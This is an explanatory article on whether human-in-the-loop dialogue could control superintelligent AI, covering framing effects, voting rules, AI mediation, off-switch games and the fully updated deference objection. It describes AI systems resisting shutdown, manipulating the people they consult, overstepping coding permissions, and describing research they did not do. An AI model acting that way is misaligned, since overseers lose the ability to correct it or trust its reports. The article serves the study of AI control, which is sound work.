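# Human-in-the-loop dialogue as a way to control superintelligent systems: the proposals and the objections

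## What it means to control a system through conversation

In human-in-the-loop control, an automated process cannot continue until a person responds. Some AI researchers have proposed this as a way to control a superintelligent system, an AI system that far exceeds the best people in nearly every kind of thinking, including persuasion. The system would present its plans to people in conversation and could act only on their answers. Proponents hope that human preferences would then steer the system, and one version of the proposal includes a six-premise argument that they would.

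The phrase "human in the loop" is older than the worry about superintelligence. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, traces it to the study of supervisory control, where a human operator programs a computer from time to time and the computer runs the process in between. One of his examples is a pilot who oversees an autopilot, which keeps flying the plane if the pilot does nothing. The proposals require a human in the loop in a stricter sense, where the process stops if the human does not respond.

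### How far the systems of late 2026 fall short

A superintelligent system differs from existing machines in its breadth. A chess program beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. IEEE's reference article *hyper intelligence* notes that the words "virtually all" domains in a common definition exclude a system that outperforms people only at a bounded set of tasks.

People disagree about how close the best current models come to superintelligence. In November 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, claimed that AI models were now mostly smarter than top scientists, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026). OpenAI's own figures from the same month are more uneven. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own,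 finished an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of jobs writing the code that delivers a model to its users. Part of the rise since March may not reflect greater ability, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, a caveat that Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) takes from the same report.

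Reliability is a particular weakness of AI agents. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work that looks finished can hide mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that requiring agents to succeed four times in five shrinks the tasks they can handle to about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Naam is sceptical of forecasts of fast progress, but he had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

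Tests outside the companies support the same conclusion. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine leading systems 15 open scientific problems, as Inc. Russia reported. None of the 135 papers met every requirement the original researchers had set, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, mostly because the system described work it had not done. The exact counts should be treated with some caution because the judge was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, which was also a contestant and ranked first, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two thirds of the time. A larger study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories found that their research was rigorous but less novel than human work and still needed human guidance, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026).

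These results all concern research and programming, so they don't show how well the same systems persuade. They may also soon be out of date. According to Infobae, one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. For now, though, any experiment on human-in-the-loop control has to use a system weaker than the superintelligent ones the proposals are meant to control.

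### Why people want a say

Rahwan gives the person in the loop two jobs. The first is to catch misbehaviour, as when a clerk notices from an applicant's photograph that a credit-scoring program may have the wrong age on file. The second is to be accountable, so that somebody bears the consequences of a mistake and has a reason to prevent it. Both jobs get harder as the machine gets better. If a system is far more capable than any engineer, a layman will not find the flaws in its calculations, and it seems unfair to blame him for approving what nobody could have checked.

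Other reasons for human control apply even if the system is more capable than people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argue for preserving individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes Altman as saying, "I don't want to be a Labrador." A well-kept dog may have a pleasant life, but it decides very little. People may also want a say as protection against other people. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026) reports his worry that a handful of companies or individuals will control the technology and leave everyone else without a voice.

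In 2023, OpenAI's *governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. The company's November 2026 essay instead emphasizes limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the essay argues that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals match human values, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If so, conversation with such a system may not give people any control over it, and the size of the capability gap matters more than the design of the questions.

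As long as alignment can't be assumed, a human veto is partly insurance against having built a misaligned system. In the replies to *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, a post on an online forum, one reader asks why imperfect individuals should control a system that is already perfectly aligned with human values. This objection holds only if somebody can first establish that the system is aligned. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it could not assume that progress in alignment and safety would keep pace with capabilities.

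### The loop, taken apart

Suppose a region is running short of water and its government has handed the planning to a superintelligent system. The system can build a dam, which would store the winter rain but flood an inhabited valley, or a desalination plant on the coast, which would work in a drought but use a lot of electricity. It must ask residents or officials before it builds either.

The system begins by forming a plan. It models rainfall, population and prices, then discards all but two possibilities. This settles much of the decision before the system consults anyone. If it dropped the idea of mending leaky pipes, for example, residents cannot choose it.

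Next the system asks a question, and much depends on who receives it, how it is worded and which facts come with it. A participant, meaning a person whose answers the system must obtain, then answers. A participant who has to choose between competing arguments is called a judge.

Finally, a rule turns the answers into permission, refusal or an order for a new plan. For example, 500 residents drawn by lot might each pick the dam, the plant or neither. If more than 250 pick the same project, the system may build it. If more than 250 pick "neither", it must draw up a new plan. Any other result, including too few replies, is a refusal, and the system builds nothing.

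A script is a set of rules, fixed in advance, for who is asked, what they are shown, how they may reply and what follows from each reply. Without one, the system would decide these things itself. Even under a strict script, the system still forms the plan and perhaps chooses when to ask. This matters because refusing also has consequences. In a water shortage, for example, the reservoirs keep falling if residents reject the plan and nothing gets built. Residents who are first asked a month before the water runs out are less free to refuse than the rules suggest.

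The choice of participants can decide the result. Rahwan reserves "human in the loop" for cases where the goal is common and uncontested, such as landing a plane safely. For decisions with broad effects he proposes "society in the loop", in which the people affected must also settle how to trade one value against another, who benefits and who loses. The water supply is a decision of this kind, because the valley would lose its houses, the city would get the water, and a desalination plant would probably raise everybody's bill. The water minister and the 500 residents could give opposite answers, and each answer would be valid under its own script.

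Deference means letting a person's answer override the system's own estimate of what is best. If a deferential system estimates that the plant is better but the residents choose the dam, it builds the dam. A system without deference might follow the script exactly but ask again next month, with wording that favours the plant.

The system might also manipulate the person before they answer. Manipulation is changing a person's answer by means they would reject if they understood them, and it can rely entirely on true statements. The planner could show every resident accurate photographs of the valley and put the plant's electricity costs, also accurate, on page 90, because it had worked out that this order would win the vote for the plant. *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* describes the extreme case, in which a system that understood people better than they understand themselves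 could lead them to any choice it liked, and their control would be an illusion. One of the replies describes a system that could manipulate people but whose builders had given it no motive to. On that view, human control through dialogue would depend on the system having the right goals.

### Three uses of a human answer

People's answers can serve as training data, as permission or as something to predict, and an argument that holds for one use may fail for another.

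Before deploying a system, developers have people label examples or rate outputs, and use this training data to shape the system's behaviour. Rahwan points out that anyone who marks an email as spam is labelling data on a small scale. In the case of the water planner, thousands of people elsewhere might have rated old reservoir schemes, and the finished system could then choose the dam without consulting anyone in the region.

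Permission comes from a live human, meaning a person the system actually asks at the moment of decision. A predicted human is a model's estimate of what that person would say. Using predicted humans, the planner could simulate its 500 residents in a few seconds and build whatever the simulation favoured, and the residents would not learn of the decision until construction began.

Asking permission is the central case of control through conversation because only then does the action wait for a person's answer. Suppose a system plans to build a dam that would flood a valley. If the system was trained on people's past ratings and the training went wrong, those ratings cannot stop the dam. If it instead predicts whether the residents would agree, an error in its model of them can lead it to approve the project on their behalf. A resident who is actually asked can object for a reason that appears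 in nobody's data, such as a family grave in the valley. Asking takes time, however, because a machine can produce questions far faster than people can consider them.

Making permission workable also involves the other two uses, prediction most directly. An approval-directed agent takes the action its overseer would rate highest after careful thought. The overseer seldom has time to think carefully about every action, so the agent must estimate the rating. An assistance game is a formal model of a machine that serves a person's preferences without knowing them. The machine learns from what the person says and does, and whether it has reason to ask depends on how uncertain its estimate is. Prediction also creates a risk, because a system that can foresee the reply to each wording of a question can choose the wording that gets the reply that best serves its objective.

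Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Amplification helps a person answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones that AI assistants answer. A verdict reached by either method could decide whether the dam goes ahead, or it could be used to train a future planner.

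### Coding agents that ask first

The nearest working example is Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described a default setting in which the agent asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). In this small version of the loop, the agent chooses a command and displays it, the user allows or denies it, and after a denial the agent can look for another approach. The agent can also present a whole plan for approval, which is closer to the question about the dam.

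Anthropic has since moved the default from asking a person for approval towards predicting what that person would approve. New Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions began to run in "auto mode" on 14 August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and an October update extended this to most Claude apps. In this mode, a separate model reviews the riskier actions as "a substitute for a human approver" (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to a person. Anthropic made the change partly because it suspected that many users were approving requests by reflex, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

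The substitute's mistakes show how predicting an answer can go wrong. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, it allowed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the model had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat a request for a tidy-up as permission to overwrite the project's history. A water planner would make the same mistake if it treated a vote for the dam as agreement to clear the valley by spring.

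A programmer also has advantages that the residents lack. She asked for the work, she can often understand the command, and if it goes wrong she may be able to restore the earlier files. The residents cannot check the planner's hydrology, and a later vote cannot restore their houses once the valley is flooded.

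## Scripted questions and the argument that preferences would steer the system

The simplest proposal for controlling a superintelligent system through conversation is a script that repeats until enough people agree. The water planner would first collect residents' hopes and worries in their own words. It would then give them its estimate of what they want, so that they could correct it, and explain its plan and the predicted consequences. After recording their reactions, it would revise the plan, repeat these steps, and then ask for approval. If approval reached a preset level, say 60 percent, the planner could act for a limited time before asking again. Otherwise, it would start over without acting.

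This approach has an advantage over giving a system a fixed goal, because nobody has to define a good water supply beforehand. Residents see the planner's first guess before anything depends on it, so even a very bad guess is acceptable. The time limit also lets them withdraw permission for anything they can still reverse.

The script leaves a great deal open, however. Suppose a resident writes, "Don't ruin the valley." She may mean her house, the river or the view, and the script does not specify how the planner would find out. A sceptic can raise the same question about every other step, such as how the planner decides that a revision has dealt with a complaint. Defenders can answer that language models already interpret ordinary speech well, and that residents would spot a misreading when the planner repeated it back to them. This is a fairly good answer about the meaning of words, but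 a system could understand exactly what the resident means and still not act on it.

Sceptics can therefore argue that the script is either unnecessary, because engineers already know how to build a system that works out what people want and does it, or ineffective, because they don't know how and the script won't restrain what they build. This argument overlooks systems that reliably follow rules but guess imperfectly at what people want. A script could be useful for those systems, provided that the residents' answers contain the right information.

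### The argument in six premises

The argument that human preferences would steer a scripted system needs six premises. The list is a reconstruction and does not come from any one proponent.

1. The system puts every consequential decision to people.
2. The people understand the decision.
3. Their answers express what they want.
4. They answer with care and sincerity.
5. The system obeys the answers.
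6. The system does not shape the answers.

If all six are true, what people want determines what they answer, and what they answer determines what the system does.

The argument fails in a different way without each premise. If the planner keeps some decisions to itself, residents steer only the others. It might ask about the dam but decide on its own which districts lose water first. Residents who do not understand the decision may approve a dam without realising that it floods the valley. If their answers do not express what they want, the planner will faithfully act on preferences that nobody holds. If they answer carelessly or insincerely, it will act on noise or on somebody else's interests. The vote only records opinions if the planner does not obey it, and if the planner shapes the answers, it is steering the residents.

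Only open disobedience would be easy to notice, because construction would begin on a project that people had rejected. After any of the other failures, the record could still show a high turnout, a clear majority and a system that did what the majority asked.

The premise that people's answers express what they want can fail even if the system is obedient and honest and the residents pay attention. Whether a superintelligent system would have any reason to obey, and whether it would choose its words to get the answer it wanted, are large, separate questions.

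### When the wording changes the answer

People can give opposite answers to the same question when its wording changes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the people given this description, 72 percent chose the first programme. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 percent chose the second programme.

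The water planner could produce the same effect by accident. It could tell residents either that the dam would keep the taps running on 80 out of every 100 days of drought, or that the taps would be dry on 20. If the dam wins under one wording and loses under the other, the vote does not show whether residents want it. A script can detect this by assigning each wording to half of the residents, and can treat the dam as approved only if it wins in both halves. This comparison would not reveal a fact that both wordings left out.

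Some answers are still useful despite framing effects. Each of the disease programmes would save 200 people on average, so respondents had little to go on except their attitude to risk. But a woman whose house stands in the valley probably won't start supporting the dam just because the question is reworded.

Sometimes a person has no settled preference about a case because they have never thought about it. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, encountered this when asking people which email addresses a website should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one that ended in .edu. Presumably the participant had not thought of universities when writing the rule.

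The study tested whether a language model could predict people's preferences better by interviewing them. It had 388 participants and covered three subjects: email addresses, articles people would like to read, and when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some participants spent five minutes answering questions from OpenAI's GPT-4, while others described their preferences in a paragraph or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted how each participant would judge new cases. The interviews led to better predictions than the written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and participants generally found them no more tiring. Interviews made up of yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, though the sample was too small to be sure of this for the question about stealing bread. On email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with a person's written description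 than with no information about the person.

This is encouraging for the script because it suggests that questioning can turn up cases a person would otherwise overlook. But the researchers tested how well GPT-4 could predict more answers from the same person a few minutes later. Its success leaves open whether people would stand by those answers after a week's thought or after seeing the consequences.

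Questioning may also create a preference where there was none. Li and colleagues looked for this by comparing the later judgements of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written descriptions, and found no difference. This is a weak test for the purpose, because it compared whole groups, so shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out, and because the writers had also spent time thinking about the subject. If preferences do form during questioning, the sixth premise can only rule out manipulation, not all influence, since every question has some influence on the answer.

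The study also gives a reason to ask live humans rather than simulate them. The researchers had GPT-4 play invented people from various backgrounds, and it imitated human answers well on articles and email addresses but badly on the ethics of stealing bread. Newer models may do better, but a planner that simulated its residents might still be able to predict their views on water pressure long before it could predict their views on flooding a valley.

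### One set of answers, three decisions

Even if every resident has a settled preference, "what they want" has no single meaning when they disagree. Suppose the 500 residents rank the options like this:

| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Dam | Plant | Neither |
| 175 | Plant | Neither | Dam |
| 125 | Neither | Dam | Plant |

The 200 want plenty of water and would rather not pay for the plant's electricity. The 175 would accept a higher bill but would rather live with shortages than flood the valley. The 125 object to spending money on either project and think the plant is the worse bargain.

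Under a majority rule that counts first choices, nothing gets built, because no option gets more than 250 of the 500 votes. The planner might then offer two options at a time, which guarantees a majority for one of them. The dam beats the plant by 325 votes to 175, and the plant beats "neither" by 375 to 125, but "neither" beats the dam by 300 to 200. These majorities form a cycle, so the order of the votes decides the outcome even though everyone votes honestly and nobody changes their mind. If residents first choose between the dam and "neither", "neither" wins and then loses to the plant. If they start with the plant and "neither", the plant wins and then loses to the dam. If they start with the dam and the plant, the dam wins and then loses to "neither".

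A unanimity rule gives every resident a veto. The dam fails because 300 residents would rather build nothing, and the plant fails because 125 would. The rule protects people in the valley from losing their homes to a majority, but it also lets 125 people keep the region short of water when the other 375 prefer the plant. It gives the planner a reason to look for plans that compensate the losers, for example by subsidizing electricity bills, though it also gives each resident a reason to hold out for a better offer.

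The approval script falls between these rules. If residents approve of any project they prefer to nothing, the plant gets 75 percent approval and the dam gets 40. A 60 percent threshold lets only the plant through, while an 80 percent threshold stops both. Whoever sets the threshold may therefore decide the result. The residents could vote on the threshold, but that vote would also need a threshold.

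### Looking for agreement instead of counting votes

The rounds of explanation and revision might make such conflicts rarer by moving people towards a plan they can share. The best evidence for this comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from researchers at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted statements for the group, the participants ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, and the system then wrote revised versions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

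In 75 of the groups, a trained member acted as the human mediator and was promised a bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead. The results for revision were stronger. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in about two thirds of cases. People might simply favour whatever they read last, so in another experiment 245 participants ranked revisions that had used their criticisms against revisions that had not, and they preferred those that had. At this scale, the cycle of explaining, listening and revising produces statements that more people accept.

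Participants' opinions also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged views without a mediator. They may have come to understand one another, or the drafts may have swayed them. Tessler and colleagues concluded that bias in the AI did not account for the shifts. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested a different kind of assistant, which suggested ways to reword messages during political arguments online. The conversations improved, but participants' positions on policy stayed the same. This suggests that an AI system can help people talk without changing what they think, at least when agreement isn't its goal.

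The Habermas Machine also relies on predictions of people's preferences more than its users might realise. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, one language model writes a batch of candidate statements, perhaps 32, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings, and the participants see only the winner or a few of the leading candidates. This simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. However, a wrong prediction could eliminate a statement without the people who would have supported it ever knowing.

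The machine can combine the rankings with the Schulze method. When three options beat one another in a circle, this method in effect disregards the narrowest majority. For the 500 residents, the narrowest majority is the one of 300 to 200 against the dam, so the method selects the dam. With the same preferences, the residents get the plant under a 60 percent approval threshold and nothing under a unanimity rule.

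Designers can adjust the rule for combining preferences to give more weight to whomever they think deserves it. Versions of an earlier system ranged from one that counted everyone's preferences equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. The weighting can also shift without anyone choosing it. According to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, the Habermas Machine at first represented majorities and minorities in proportion to their size, but gave minorities extra weight after processing the criticisms.

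Critics have questioned whether deliberation should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to end in consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. The dam example supports her point about voting rules.

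These experiments can show only a limited amount about a water planner. No law changed because of a group's statement, so participants could be generous to the other side without giving anything up. The machine also didn't teach them anything about the subject. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine looks for common ground among people who are already informed, and that informing them would take a separate system. Few people could discuss the hydrology of a reservoir from general knowledge, the way most can discuss the voting age.

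Seeking agreement can also favour vague statements. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) complain in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that an earlier public consultation on AI behaviour produced principles such as "The AI should always do the right thing". A planner could win nearly everyone's approval for a safe, fair and affordable water supply and then claim that either project fitted the description.

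Their own method is meant to find agreement on something more specific. GPT-4 interviewed 500 people, a sample representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult request. One request came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. If a participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their life and what they had paid attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of what the person thinks is important to attend to in that kind of situation. 97 percent of participants arrived at a card.

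Participants then read stories in which somebody moved from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" contained 85 values and 100 arrows. When participants saw where their own value was on the graph, 89 percent thought its position was fair.

The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm first designed for ranking web pages, which counts chains of arrows as well as direct votes. This can bring out knowledge that few participants have. "Informed autonomy" was the most common value among people who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank list but fell slightly in a simple count of votes.

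For the water planner, a moral graph might show that the city and the valley agree on more than their votes suggest. Both might think it wiser, for instance, to try every cheaper measure before destroying homes. But the graph might not settle who loses if those measures fail. Klingefjord and colleagues expect conflicts in which one side must lose to appear as circles of arrows, and for these they can suggest only separate AI models for different groups, or another method such as voting. Their trial produced just one small circle, but it concerned advice from a chatbot. Good advice can often satisfy both sides, whereas the water planner can't build the dam without flooding the valley.

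GPT-4 also wrote the stories, following instructions to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway the people judging it, but they hope that a superintelligent system could one day add its own values and arrows for people to check. People would then have to resist bad stories from a system far better at writing them than GPT-4.

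OpenAI supported the moral graph work through a programme that funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to participate in AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and found that the projects shared several mostly unspoken assumptions. The designers of a script could build in such assumptions too.

### The questions people are willing to answer

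The people in these experiments had agreed to take part. A system that approaches strangers will often get no reply, as Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*. Their agent posted questions under people's photographs on Instagram to improve a program that recognises what is in a picture. It asked 236,000 questions over eight months, and the share that received an informative answer rose from 22 to 33 percent. When human editors reworded the agent's questions, the share was 37 percent.

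The agent improved because the researchers rewarded it both for getting replies and for learning something new. An agent rewarded only for learning asked longer and harder questions, and its response rate fell to 12.3 percent. An agent rewarded only for replies got the most replies, but it settled on easy questions, such as the colour of a shirt or the time of day, and stopped improving. Even the agent rewarded for both came to ask fewer "why" questions.

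A water planner would need answers to those questions. If its designers judged it by the number of replies, it could collect thousands and still not know why residents opposed the dam. A script that fixes the questions in advance would prevent this drift, but it would still have to deal with residents who didn't reply. If only 33 percent of the 500 residents replied, no project could get the 251 votes it needed, even if all 165 respondents agreed. Residents would surely care more about a dam than a stranger cares about a question under a holiday photograph. But those with the most to lose would be the most likely to reply, so a rule that counted only the replies would give them disproportionate influence.

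People who distrust AI may also stay away. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which information about AI-run deliberation made people, especially AI sceptics, less willing to join in. The residents most inclined to refuse the planner permission could therefore be missing from the vote.

One response is to ask less of people by having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf, as *Habermolt* (2026) proposes. It notes that an AI mediator speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. With a representative, a resident who would never have replied would have a voice of sorts, but the planner would be getting its permission from a prediction of what the resident would say.

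## Why an uncertain system would have reason to ask and obey

Even a well-designed script gives a superintelligent system no reason to follow it. A system with a fixed goal may have a reason not to follow it, because people who refuse permission or switch the system off prevent it from reaching the goal. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A water planner whose only goal was to store as much water as possible would store more if it found a way round a vote against the dam.

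Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues want to remove this motive by changing the machine's goal. The machine would aim to give people what they want, but it would be unsure what that is. It would treat a refusal as evidence that its plan was bad, so it would have a reason to ask before acting and to accept the answer.

### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, the person and the machine receive the same payoff, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. The machine starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each thing the person might want, and updates it as it observes what she says and does. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the work of Russell's research centre, gives the example of a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park every Saturday. One Saturday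 the park is on fire and their mother barricades the door, screaming at the robot not to go. A robot with fixed instructions would ignore her, but one playing an assistance game would conclude that she doesn't want the children in the park.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues reduced the question of obedience to a single decision. The machine can take a planned action at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

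Suppose an action is worth U to the person and switching the machine off is worth 0. The machine is uncertain about U, so it values acting at once at the average of U over the possibilities. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the machine off when U is negative, so waiting for her decision is worth the average of max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off. It is strictly better than both whenever the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

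The machine has reason to defer only because the person's choice depends on U. It gains by leaving its off switch within reach of somebody who presses it for good reasons, but not by leaving itself exposed to lightning, which is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one.

### The value of asking, in numbers

Suppose the water planner is uncertain how much the residents care about the valley. It gives the dam a 70 percent chance of being worth +10 to them and a 30 percent chance of being worth −20. Building without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 on average, and building nothing is worth 0. If the planner asks somebody who always knows what the residents want, the dam goes ahead only in the good case, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = +7 on average. That is 6 points more than building without asking, because a refusal prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6.

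Now suppose the person answers wrongly with probability e, whether the dam is good or bad. A good dam goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. This beats acting without asking as long as e is below 6/13, about 0.46, so at this level of doubt the planner should consult even someone who is right only slightly more than half the time.

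The planner has much less reason to ask once it is fairly sure that the dam is a good idea:

| Chance that the dam is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a reliable person | Asking wins if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

If a system puts the probability that its action is right at 0.99, a person who is right 95 times in 100 is no longer worth asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because the car is the better judge of what it should do. A machine that is completely certain of a person's preferences defers only if that person never makes a mistake.

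The type of mistake also matters. A resident who approves everything lets through the bad dams along with the good ones, so asking her is worth +1, the same as not asking. In this model, the programmers who approve a coding agent's requests by reflex give it no reason to ask.

Asking must also cause little or no loss. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the main results of the original game depend on this assumption. At 0.99, consulting even an infallible person gains the planner only 0.2 points. If the delay loses the region 0.3 points of water, the planner should build without asking.

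The original study assumes that people rarely go wrong when much is at stake, which is more optimistic than assuming a constant error rate. This seems reasonable for someone choosing between a good restaurant and a terrible one, but less so for residents judging a superintelligent planner's hydrology, because they may understand the largest decisions least. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and the assumption that the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve. It finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics, whatever the machine's beliefs and the pattern of human errors.

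*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a slightly more realistic setup, where the person first communicates some preferences and the machine estimates the rest with a learned model. If the person is fully rational, the machine never disables its off switch. If her rationality is limited, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. The practical advice is to avoid learned models that give a single best guess about people's preferences with no measure of doubt.

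Engineers could build a machine that always stays unsure, but it would sometimes ask when it would do better to act. Suppose the evidence supports a 99 percent chance that the dam is good, but the engineers have fixed the planner's estimate at 70 percent, and the person it asks is wrong one time in ten. The planner will ask, and the residents will get 8.89 points on average instead of the 9.7 they would have got from a better calibrated planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows more steeply as the machine has more actions to choose from. A superintelligent system would have a great many, so its owners would be under pressure to let it act on its own estimates.

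### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, which is a strange assumption to make about a superintelligent system. Garber and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by not asking.

In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of them, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

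| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which system its code is for. She should refuse if her computer has the old system, because running the code would lose 1 point on average, and agree if it has the new one, because she would gain 2. With refusals counted as 0, the average payoff is +1. The assistant can do better by running code for the old system without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asking only about code for the new system, which might crash the computer. This raises the average to +1.75, partly because the user now knows that the assistant has code for the new system whenever it asks.

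If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could ask every time and the average would be +2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine that can pass on everything it has observed loses nothing by always deferring. But when the machine can pass on only part of what it has observed, more communication can make it ask less. They construct games in which one additional message takes the machine from always asking to almost never asking. Giving the person more information of her own can also reduce how often the machine asks.

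The water planner is in the partial position because it could not convey its whole model of the region's rainfall, geology and prices to a resident, and residents know things about their lives that they haven't told it. A better briefing might help residents decide well, but the proofs don't guarantee that it would also make the planner more willing to ask them.

In the file example, nothing has gone wrong when the assistant skips the question, because it does so for the user's benefit and the payoffs include everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs in a real machine may leave some of it out. They also admit that they don't know how often their more surprising cases would arise in practice, since they built them to prove that such cases exist. Their games last a single round, and the person in them reasons perfectly.

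The second half of their theorem is more worrying for human control. If the machine already knows everything the person knows, it never needs to ask.

### Learning what people want, then ignoring them

A planner would not start out knowing everything about the residents, but it could find out. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* details an objection based on this, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The objection is that a machine that defers because it is uncertain has a reason to reduce its uncertainty, and once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer.

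Here is a simplified version of the argument with invented numbers. The planner has narrowed what the region wants to two possibilities, which it considers equally likely. A perfect plan for either one is worth 10 if that possibility is correct and 0 if it isn't, so picking one is worth 5 on average. The planner could also let people switch it off and manage the water themselves. They are worse engineers, but they know what they want, and the planner expects the result to be worth 6. If these were its only options, it would let them switch it off.

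However, the planner could also prevent people from switching it off, study them until it knows which possibility is correct, and then carry out the perfect plan, for a value close to 10. If it can foresee that it will learn the answer, it already has a reason to keep people away from the switch.

Arbital argues that engineers couldn't prevent this by making the machine believe that it can't learn what people want, because it would then have no reason to think that people's decision to switch it off is a good one. The machine has reason to defer only if people's behaviour reveals their preferences, and in that case it can also learn those preferences by watching people.

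Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem. In their game, the machine can learn only from the person's decision about the switch. They acknowledged that a machine with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and only then decide whether to act.

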